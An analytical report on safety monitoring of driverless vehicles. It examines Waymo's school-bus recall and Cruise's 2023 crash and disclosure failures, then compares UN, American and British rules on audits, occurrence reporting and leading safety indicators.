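Release 14 is hypothetical, but Waymo had a similar problem in autumn 2025. A new software release changed how its vehicles predicted the behaviour of other road users, and some of the vehicles began to drive past stopped school buses. Two years earlier, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. In both cases, official filings and investigators' reports let us work out which safety claim failed and who noticed.

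### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on a swing-out arm, which it uses while children get on or off. All 50 states require other drivers to stop, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The safety claim is therefore easy to write: the vehicle stops for the bus and stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is folded back.

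Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains one way this claim failed. Waymo's vehicles have features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed the prediction method. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a vehicle waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the vehicle drove on while the stop arm was still out. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

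Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while students were getting off. News coverage of the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA, the federal regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident, but describes earlier ones as likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

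The Austin school district also learned of the problem through the Atlanta incident. It had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, mainly to catch human drivers. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief says that no bus driver had reported a Waymo vehicle. Staff found the violations when they reviewed the footage after the Atlanta incident, and nobody had been counting driverless cars separately before then.

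Waymo also had its own count, and in October its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of vehicles passing buses with the stop arm out. The recall filing gives neither the rates nor a threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether an alarm or the publicity prompted that analysis. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises Waymo for acting only under public pressure. The entry for 22 September in Waymo's chronology doesn't settle the matter, because Waymo wrote the chronology in December and recognised the significance of that event only later.

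On 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November, the last of them 56 days after that event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, after all of them had received the new software.

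### Did the fix work?

Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counts 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five had happened since Waymo's letter. In one, the vehicle drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law.

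Some vehicles did not receive the fix until 17 November, so those five passes don't prove that it failed. The later passes are better evidence that it did. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 illegal passes by mid-January. Two or three of them came after the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests in early December.

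Waymo refused to suspend its service. It said it believed the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo later told an Austin television station that it had seen "material improvement".

The district's count shows that the vehicles were still breaking the rule, but not whether the fix helped somewhat or did nothing. Allowing for holidays, there were roughly five school weeks between 20 November and mid-January. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight passes in that time, and it recorded five. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a 24% chance of recording five or fewer.

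Measuring the improvement requires knowing how many stopped buses the vehicles met. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asks Waymo the questions an engineer would ask when setting up an SPI: how many stopped buses each vehicle met, how Waymo first learned of each incident, and how it monitors whether its vehicles obey the signals on buses.

Such an indicator could count illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses, with a threshold that Waymo set before releasing the fix. Some of the encounters counted should be ones recorded by the bus cameras, in case the vehicles fail to recognise some buses. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, the fleet would have to meet about 3,000 stopped buses without an illegal pass. Until then, Waymo could accurately have told the district only that it had installed a fix and was still testing whether it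 worked.

Waymo's crash rate could not reveal that its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, because the company reported no collisions from the fault. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that when the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That figure may be correct, but it does not count illegal passes that cause no crash.

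### More than one way to pass a bus

In its recall filing, Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations from 25 September to 14 November, so at least seven of the 19 passes Austin had counted by 20 November were not among them. Some of the others may have involved the same fault without leading to a citation. But Koopman points out that in many of the videos the vehicle doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. A fault that makes a waiting vehicle set off too early cannot explain that.

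A pass on 12 January 2026 involved a different error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but changing how the software treats priority vehicles would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

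Each kind of failure needs its own indicator.

| What happened | Evidence | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle waited, then set off too early | Waymo's recall filing | Early departures per 1,000 stops for school buses |
| The vehicle did not stop | Koopman's reading of the videos; the cause is unknown | Failures to stop per 1,000 stopped buses, checked against bus cameras |
| An assistant gave a wrong answer | The NTSB's account of one incident | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions about school buses |

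Waymo could have eliminated the early departures without much changing the total number of illegal passes. It therefore needs one indicator for the fault, to check whether the repair worked, and another for all illegal passes, to check whether the safety claim is true.

A process audit would probably have missed the original fault. The faulty software was widely deployed for about nine weeks, so an annual audit would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of falling in that period. An auditor might have asked whether Waymo tested each release on stopped school buses, but even a yes would not have ruled out this interaction between two features. An audit in December would have been more useful, because the auditor could have asked what measurement supported the statement that the updates had improved the vehicles' performance, and who had checked it. TÜV SÜD's audit of remote assistance, which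 Waymo announced in November 2025, did not prevent the wrong answer in January. One error is weak evidence about the quality of the training, but it is a reason to measure how accurate the answers are.

### Human drivers pass buses too

Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. Koopman compares Waymo with human drivers by dividing each group's passes by its number of vehicles. Waymo had 24 passes and about 200 cars in the city, or 12%, while he estimates the human figure at around 1%.

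This comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because a robotaxi drives much further than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles work out to about 1,000 miles a week per vehicle, perhaps four or five times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for that reduces the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. This is still rough, because nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars meet a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give them, so the claim to be better than human drivers is also impossible to check.

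Koopman's other comparison is harder to answer. According to the district's police, about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. A ticket usually changes the driver's behaviour. Waymo's cars share software, so ticketing one changes nothing until engineers find the fault and fix it for the whole fleet.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside the ODD until it had a proven fix. He lists narrower options than stopping the service for eight hours a day, such as avoiding known bus stops at their scheduled times or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting off. Suspending the service might have replaced Waymo's vehicles with more dangerous human drivers near the buses, if Waymo was right that its vehicles were already safer, but it had not published the evidence for that. Avoiding the stops would also have disrupted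 the service much less than a suspension.

Waymo has restricted its service for other faults. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a vehicle drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits while engineers worked on a remedy. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after another fault let vehicles enter closed freeway construction zones, according to a separate NHTSA recall notice. These cases show that the company can narrow its ODD before a repair is ready, but not why it made a different choice about the buses.

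### Where the bus case stands

The NTSB added an illegal pass by a Waymo vehicle on 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

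NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. If the problem began with the school year, the buses ran for about 13 weeks before the fix was complete and for more than 30 weeks between the fix and the query. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate of incidents, most of them would still have happened after it.

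Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that this is the company's own claim. If the claim is complete, and if Austin's cameras and ticketing worked as before, it is good evidence of improvement there. At an average of one illegal pass every five weeks, the chance of seeing none in the roughly 20 school weeks since March would be only 2%. The claim is much weaker evidence about cities whose buses have no cameras.

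Waymo's claim and NHTSA's could both be true, because most of the later incidents may have happened between November and March. The incident dates and the number of encounters would show whether they did, but NHTSA's public summary marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, because General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph. The human driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

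Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to investigate the technical causes. Exponent found that the ADS had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, and the software responded to side impacts by pulling over instead of staying where it was. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

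The claim that failed was that after hitting something, the taxi moves only if moving is safe. Pulling over is normally a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre because it clears the lane, but it depends on the software knowing what the vehicle has hit and where that person or object is now.

In its November 2023 recall filing, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver, so even at the highest estimated rate, the expected number of such collisions was 0.5.

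An indicator based on smaller collisions could have given an earlier warning. After every contact, even a scraped bumper, reviewers can compare the software's record of what the vehicle hit, and where, with the video. If the record were wrong in five of 50 minor contacts, the operator would have good reason to keep its vehicles stopped after a collision until a person had checked the scene. This indicator is reasonable, but there is no proof that it would have prevented the injury, because the published findings don't establish whether Cruise's software made such errors in earlier collisions.

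In this case, an audit might have been as effective as an indicator. An auditor who read the hazard analysis could have asked, without any driving data, what the taxi does when someone is underneath it. She would still have needed a test to learn whether the software could recognise that situation.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise also asked the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its disclosures. The firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC, GM Cruise Holdings LLC, and General Motors Holdings LLC* (2024) found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met the California DMV on 3 October. At meetings with regulators that day, staff planned to play the video rather than describe what it showed. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The company's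 public statement and its first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

Cruise and the DMV disagreed about how much of the video Cruise had played. The DMV received the full recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and changed the software so that a taxi would stay still after a collision like this one. Its chief executive resigned.

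Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. That last finding deserves limited weight, because Cruise commissioned the report into its own conduct and, in a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, after a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. The technical findings are more convincing, because they counted against the company and explained a fault that it then had to correct.

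Cruise's early account accurately described the first part of the crash, in which a human driver hit the woman first and the taxi braked. A crash database entry based on that account would have recorded one collision, started by another driver. The collision count would have been correct, but the entry would have omitted the most important failure. Any indicator that depends on the operator's description of an event has this serious weakness. A regulator can reduce it by obtaining the whole recording, up to the vehicle's final stop, and comparing it with the written report.

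The Austin school district had its own cameras, so it could dispute Waymo's assurances within days. Cruise held the clearest record of what happened in San Francisco, and the DMV took eleven days to get all of it. Outside recordings also have gaps, but an operator cannot edit them or decide when to release them.

### Rules for getting out of the way

In both cases, the software moved a vehicle to avoid obstructing others when the vehicle should have stayed still. Waymo's vehicles drove on so as not to hold up a bus, and Cruise's taxi pulled over to clear the lane. An operator has good reason to count obstructions and try to reduce them, but it should also count the times its vehicles moved when they should have waited. Otherwise engineers could improve the obstruction figure by making the vehicles too ready to move.

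The documents don't show that pressure to reduce obstructions caused either fault, and two cases are too few to show how common this kind of error is. The documents also leave out faults that somebody caught in time, as do the accident reports on failed audits, so they can't show how often monitoring succeeds. They also can't show which company's vehicles were safer overall.

Hindsight also makes the right indicator look obvious. Before September 2025, the claim that a vehicle stays stopped for a school bus would have been one of hundreds in a safety case, and engineers would have had no particular reason to expect a new prediction method to make it false. The taxi operator can narrow the search for indicators by listing every rule that lets its vehicles move off from a stop and testing each new release on recordings in which the correct response is to wait.

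## What regulators require: audits, occurrence reports and indicators

How much a regulator learns from a company, and how soon, depends largely on what the law makes the company report. NHTSA opened its first investigation of the school bus incidents after news coverage, and California's DMV waited eleven days for the full recording of the Cruise crash. The UN rules, American federal rules and Britain's new Act differ a good deal in what they require, but none yet sets common leading indicators that every company must report.

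### Two UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two closely related sets of rules on automated driving. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for countries that belong to a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

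Neither rule bound manufacturers immediately. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected it to do so about a month after the vote. GTR 26 needed only the vote, but countries still have to put it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country should start that process, and any country that finds it cannot adopt the rule must explain why in writing.

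Both rules combine an audited SMS, a safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR), which requires the manufacturer to monitor its deployed vehicles and report specified events. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these three than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Because approval rests heavily on documents, the reports after launch are especially important.

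Under the January 2026 draft of GTR 26, the authority audits the SMS, checks the manufacturer's simulation tools and assesses the safety case. Each country can add confirmatory tests. The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) points out that it does not specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer or what qualifications they need.

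Under Regulation 185, one country can accept another's approval. When Switzerland asked whether the rule on authorities' competence also covers the country that receives the approved vehicle, Britain's representative answered that it covers only the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Accepting a foreign approval saves a lot of repeated work, but a city in the receiving country then depends on how well the foreign authority ran its audit.

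### What a manufacturer reports under the UN rules

The January draft requires reports on individual occurrences as well as periodic reports. It distinguishes "significant" from "critical" occurrences and sets the thresholds in an annex. The thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow.

The rules also use delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. Suppose a 2,000 kg van at 20 km/h runs into a stationary vehicle and the two move on together. The stationary vehicle's delta-v is 10 km/h if it weighs 2,000 kg and 16 km/h if it weighs 500 kg. A lighter vehicle therefore reaches the same threshold in a milder collision. Britain has questioned how the criterion applies to the lightest vehicles the rules cover, and the European Commission wants delta-v thresholds for every category.

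Manufacturers must also report some problems that have not caused a crash, including performance issues that present an unreasonable risk to safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to explain such an issue as a deviation, degradation or limitation that affects the driving within the declared ODD and presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond expected variability. The same proposal would delete a reference to identified reductions in safety margins, which would be a loss because most leading indicators measure shrinking margins.

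Maintenance and repair problems are also reportable. A proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would replace the example of fitted hardware that does not meet its safety specification with that of someone not following the manufacturer's repair instructions. Neither example clearly covers a depot that has stopped cleaning its lenses every night.

In November 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles submitted a guidance document to help manufacturers and authorities apply both rules. It covers SMS processes, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The May draft was written "without introducing new obligations". Such guidance can help authorities interpret a threshold the same way, but it cannot require a manufacturer to report an indicator that the rules leave out.

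### What the adopted text lacks

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Three of them would fill the gaps that matter most for monitoring.

The first is that there is no common set of leading SPIs. Manufacturers may well use such indicators in their own safety cases, but each can choose different ones. The Commission supports its proposal with its analysis of the SHRP2 driving data.

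Another gap is in the occurrence classes, which the Commission wants to base on objective, measurable criteria. British officials found more basic faults in the text. They called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent and listed undefined units and calculations, missing rows in the reporting templates, and templates that divide a vehicle's damage areas differently. Two companies could report identical crashes in different classes, which would mislead an authority comparing their totals.

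The Commission also proposes an explicit path from a finding in service to corrective action and a review of the approval. Authorities that grant approvals under UN vehicle regulations can normally withdraw them if the vehicles no longer conform, but it is hard to know when a pattern of reports should prompt a review. If a manufacturer reports four similar near misses in a month and the rules don't specify a response, the authority may simply file the reports, and the manufacturer would have no clear way to predict what the authority will do.

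According to a separate British paper, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. A manufacturer could therefore have a duty that nobody has clear instructions to check.

The UN group plans to work on amendments from 2026 to 2028. A new series of workshops will also cover how to apply the existing rules. Their secretaries come from the TÜV Association, whose members carry out audits and inspections, and from the carmakers' international association. Both associations know the practical problems well but have a commercial interest in how much auditing the rules require.

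### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance objects to the reporting thresholds in the January draft. It argues that "medical attention" could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that detecting ambulances to find out whether anyone was hurt would be technically hard and could produce false reports. It also argues that an automated car may need a tow just because a minor collision broke a sensor.

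Jang's analysis of American crash reports supports the objection to towing as a reporting threshold, since it found far more tows of automated vehicles than of the vehicles they collided with. But the Alliance proposes copying the thresholds in the American reporting order, which also requires companies to report any crash of an automated vehicle that ends in a tow. Copying them would leave the towing problem in place, though it would solve the problem of counting injuries that need only a bandage, because the order counts only people taken to hospital for treatment.

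The Alliance also fears duplicate reporting, because American manufacturers already report crashes, claims and possible defects under other rules. A company can reasonably ask to send each crash report only once. The argument is weaker against reporting leading indicators, because the American crash order does not collect them.

The Alliance also objects to the requirement that the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions". This is in effect an indicator with a threshold of zero, which the Alliance argues no driving system could meet. It would prefer a standard of no unreasonable risk. That standard is more realistic, but no one can test it against a fleet's record without a numerical threshold, and the Alliance does not suggest one.

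The hardest objection to answer concerns lawsuits. People who sue a company in American courts can demand its documents, and the UN rules would create many more documents, including analyses of what went wrong. The Alliance wants internal safety analyses protected from use as admissions. Engineers may write less candid reports if there is no protection, but too much could deprive an injured person of the best evidence of what happened.

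Regulators also ask for root causes in these reports, which will become harder to supply. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. In the release 14 example, engineers found the fault by removing one change at a time until the delay disappeared. With an end-to-end model, there might be no separate braking rule to remove, so the report could only describe when the taxis braked late.

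### America's crash-reporting order

No federal rule in the United States requires an audit of a company's SMS or approval of its safety case before launch. NHTSA relies mainly on its powers to investigate and recall vehicles, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as the way the agency evaluates their safety. It learns what to investigate through Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires 106 named companies to report crashes. The order also covers driver assistance systems, but it is stricter for an ADS. The table gives the reporting deadlines from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

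| Crash with the ADS engaged, or engaged in the 30 seconds before | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company has notice |
| Other property damage, if it is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the ADS vehicle hit something | 15th of the next month |
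| Important new information about a reported crash | 15th of the next month |

A company has "notice" once it receives an allegation from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. This is a good rule because it stops companies from delaying a report for weeks while they decide what happened.

NHTSA reduced the reporting duties in 2025. It ended the one-day deadline for reporting certain crashes, stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report, and exempted many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. It estimates that the reporting work fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

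The exemption for minor crashes removes some useful evidence. In 14 of the taxi operator's crashes in the earlier example, a taxi braked for something harmless and the car behind ran into it. If ten of these caused less than $1,000 of damage and none of the serious outcomes in the table, NHTSA would receive reports of only four. The agency accepts that automated vehicles can contribute to crashes even when another vehicle hits them, but in its experience minor collisions are less likely to yield useful information.

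### What NHTSA chose not to collect

In March 2026, NHTSA invited comments on renewing the order for three years. It received fourteen and kept the order unchanged (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It declined to add near misses, total mileage or independent verification of the reports.

NHTSA left out near misses because of the extra work. A rough calculation supports this reason, assuming companies had to report every near miss. NHTSA expects 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, at two hours each. If there were 10 to 15 near-crashes for every crash, as in the data on human drivers, companies would file another 54,000 to 81,000 reports a year and spend 109,000 to 163,000 hours on them. At NHTSA's average labour cost, that is about $14 million to $21 million a year.

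Monthly totals would cost much less than individual reports. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report ADS crashes spent two hours a month sending its mileage and its count of near misses, the work would take 1,608 hours a year and cost about $200,000. The cost would be higher at first because companies would also have to agree on what to count and build the software to count it. Even so, the reporting burden is a much stronger argument against individual reports than against totals.

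NHTSA also argues that the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. It did ask Waymo how many stopped school buses its vehicles had encountered, but only after it suspected a problem. The order had produced no warning, because passing a stopped school bus without hitting anything is not a reportable crash.

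NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the plan was still on the federal agenda in July, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The rulemaking would be the natural time to add monthly totals.

### A withdrawn programme and a patchwork of rules

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme in the United States for companies that make or run automated vehicles. Independent assessors would have examined each company's safety case and its compliance with industry standards, according to comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025). NHTSA (2024) also proposed periodic reports, reports after particular events and a process for resolving concerns.

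The Alliance questioned who would count as an independent third party and how such assessments could fit with self-certification. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 25 June 2026, the day after the UN vote. It cited a re-evaluation, the comments it had received and progress on its other initiatives. The programme would have been voluntary, so the least careful companies could have stayed out.

On 31 July, NHTSA began collecting comments for new guidance, which may include chapters on the SMS, the safety case, data reporting and continuous fleet monitoring. The comment period runs until July 2027. The guidance will be voluntary, so it will not replace a reporting duty. Several bills in Congress could create a federal framework, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still described them as proposals in June.

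California's DMV also receives police notices of noncompliance for violations that caused no crash, which the federal crash order does not cover. The DMV can restrict a fleet in response. The number of notices depends on where officers are, so it is a poor measure of the violation rate, but a single notice can reveal a problem that no crash report would include.

NHTSA wants to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules with consistent federal ones. Companies would benefit from a single reporting form. But if federal law displaced state reporting requirements without adding similar ones, regulators would know less about how the vehicles drive.

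### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government more control over vehicles already in use than the American system does. It requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

Every authorised vehicle has a company that is responsible for how it drives. The government must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, compare it with the safety principles and publish its findings. If there is a problem, the government can order the company to fix it, fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false safety information can commit a crime, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured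 as a result.

Two other powers make the government less dependent on the company. The government can require police forces and local authorities to report incidents, and it can appoint inspectors to find out why an incident happened without assigning blame. Using such inspectors partly addresses the carmakers' worry about candour, because an engineer may speak more freely to someone who is not looking for someone to blame.

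The Act does not name any SPIs or thresholds and leaves most of the detail to regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole framework working in the second half of 2027. Until those details are settled, the Act's powers are defined more clearly than the measurements that would trigger their use.

TRL's monitoring framework, funded by Britain's transport department, is one way to fill the gap because it combines audits of safety management systems with indicators named in the safety case. Its main weakness is that TRL had to choose the leading indicators before anyone could establish their link with harm.

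### What each regulator would have heard about release 14

When release 14 doubled the taxis' late braking, nobody was hurt, but the claim that they braked in time had become false.

In the United States, the operator would have had nothing to report under the federal order, because no taxi had hit anything or contributed to a crash. California's DMV might have heard about the problem if a police officer had seen a taxi stop inside a crossing and issued a notice.

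Under the UN rules, whether the operator must report the delay depends on how it interprets "performance issue". A cautious company would report that its taxis could no longer always stop in time. Another might decide that the delay was within expected variability, especially as it had lowered the speed limit on the first evening. That decision becomes easier to defend if the guidance no longer mentions reduced safety margins.

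TRL's framework is the clearest. It would require the operator to tell the regulator immediately, because the event showed that its safety case no longer held. Under this rule, nobody has to list every dangerous event in advance. But the rule works only if the safety case contains the claim that failed, and the operator had not included its half-second response time as a claim.

### Checking what companies report

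In all these systems, the company usually decides whether an event meets the threshold, how to describe it and what caused it. The company has to do much of this work because it has the best data, but it can leave out important facts. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

NHTSA compares company reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints. This comparison works fairly well for serious crashes, which other people tend to notice, but not for late braking or missed detections, because the only record may be on the company's computers.

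NHTSA rejected independent verification partly because it would delay the reports. That is a good reason not to verify reports before submission, but a regulator could check a sample afterwards. If an operator has marked 1% of its dangerous stops as harmless, a regulator that reviews recordings of 300 randomly chosen dangerous stops has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was marked wrongly. To make the sample fair, the regulator should draw it from the full list of stops, before the operator has sorted them.

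Such a sample still leaves out pedestrians the taxi never detected, so the regulator also needs evidence from other sources. Britain's power to require reports from local authorities could be particularly useful for this.

Confidentiality makes outside checking harder. NHTSA publishes crash data every month but removes personal details and information that companies claim is confidential. Federal law prevents it from sharing this information even with state governments, so a state transport department that wants to know why a vehicle stopped on its highway may have to ask the company.

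A full safety case contains secrets worth protecting, such as how the system works, where it is weak and what the company has spent years learning. The Alliance wants regulators to collect only what they need, bind reviewers to confidentiality and publish redacted versions. It also wants assessors to keep what they learn from one company out of their assessment of another. This protects trade secrets, but it could stop an assessor who has seen a dangerous fault at one company from looking for the same fault at the next.

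Regulators can avoid part of this conflict by publishing some information and restricting access to the rest. They could publish a fleet's mileage, its count of late brakings and the threshold it set, because these reveal little about its software. The safety case and raw recordings could go only to reviewers under a duty of confidentiality, who should still be free to warn the regulator about a type of fault without saying which company had it. Public totals would need explanation, because a company that counts more carefully may look worse than one that misses half its events.

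The table compares the main systems. It includes the European Commission's amendments and TRL's framework, although both are only proposals.

| System | Audits and assessments | Reports | Leading indicators | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | SMS, safety case and simulation tools | Significant and critical occurrences, and periodic reports | No common set | Grant or refuse approval under Regulation 185; powers under GTR 26 depend on national law |
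| European Commission's proposals | The same, with harmonised SMS audits | Occurrences with measurable criteria | Yes | Follow an explicit path from findings to correction and review of the approval |
| United States, federal | None required before launch | Crashes | No | Demand information, investigate and seek a recall |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Details left largely to regulations | Details left largely to regulations | None named in the Act | Order corrections, fine the company, and suspend or withdraw authorisation |
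| TRL's framework for Britain | SMS, before approval and during deployment | SPI results, and any event that undermines the safety case | Yes | Examine the evidence for each threshold and develop common ones |
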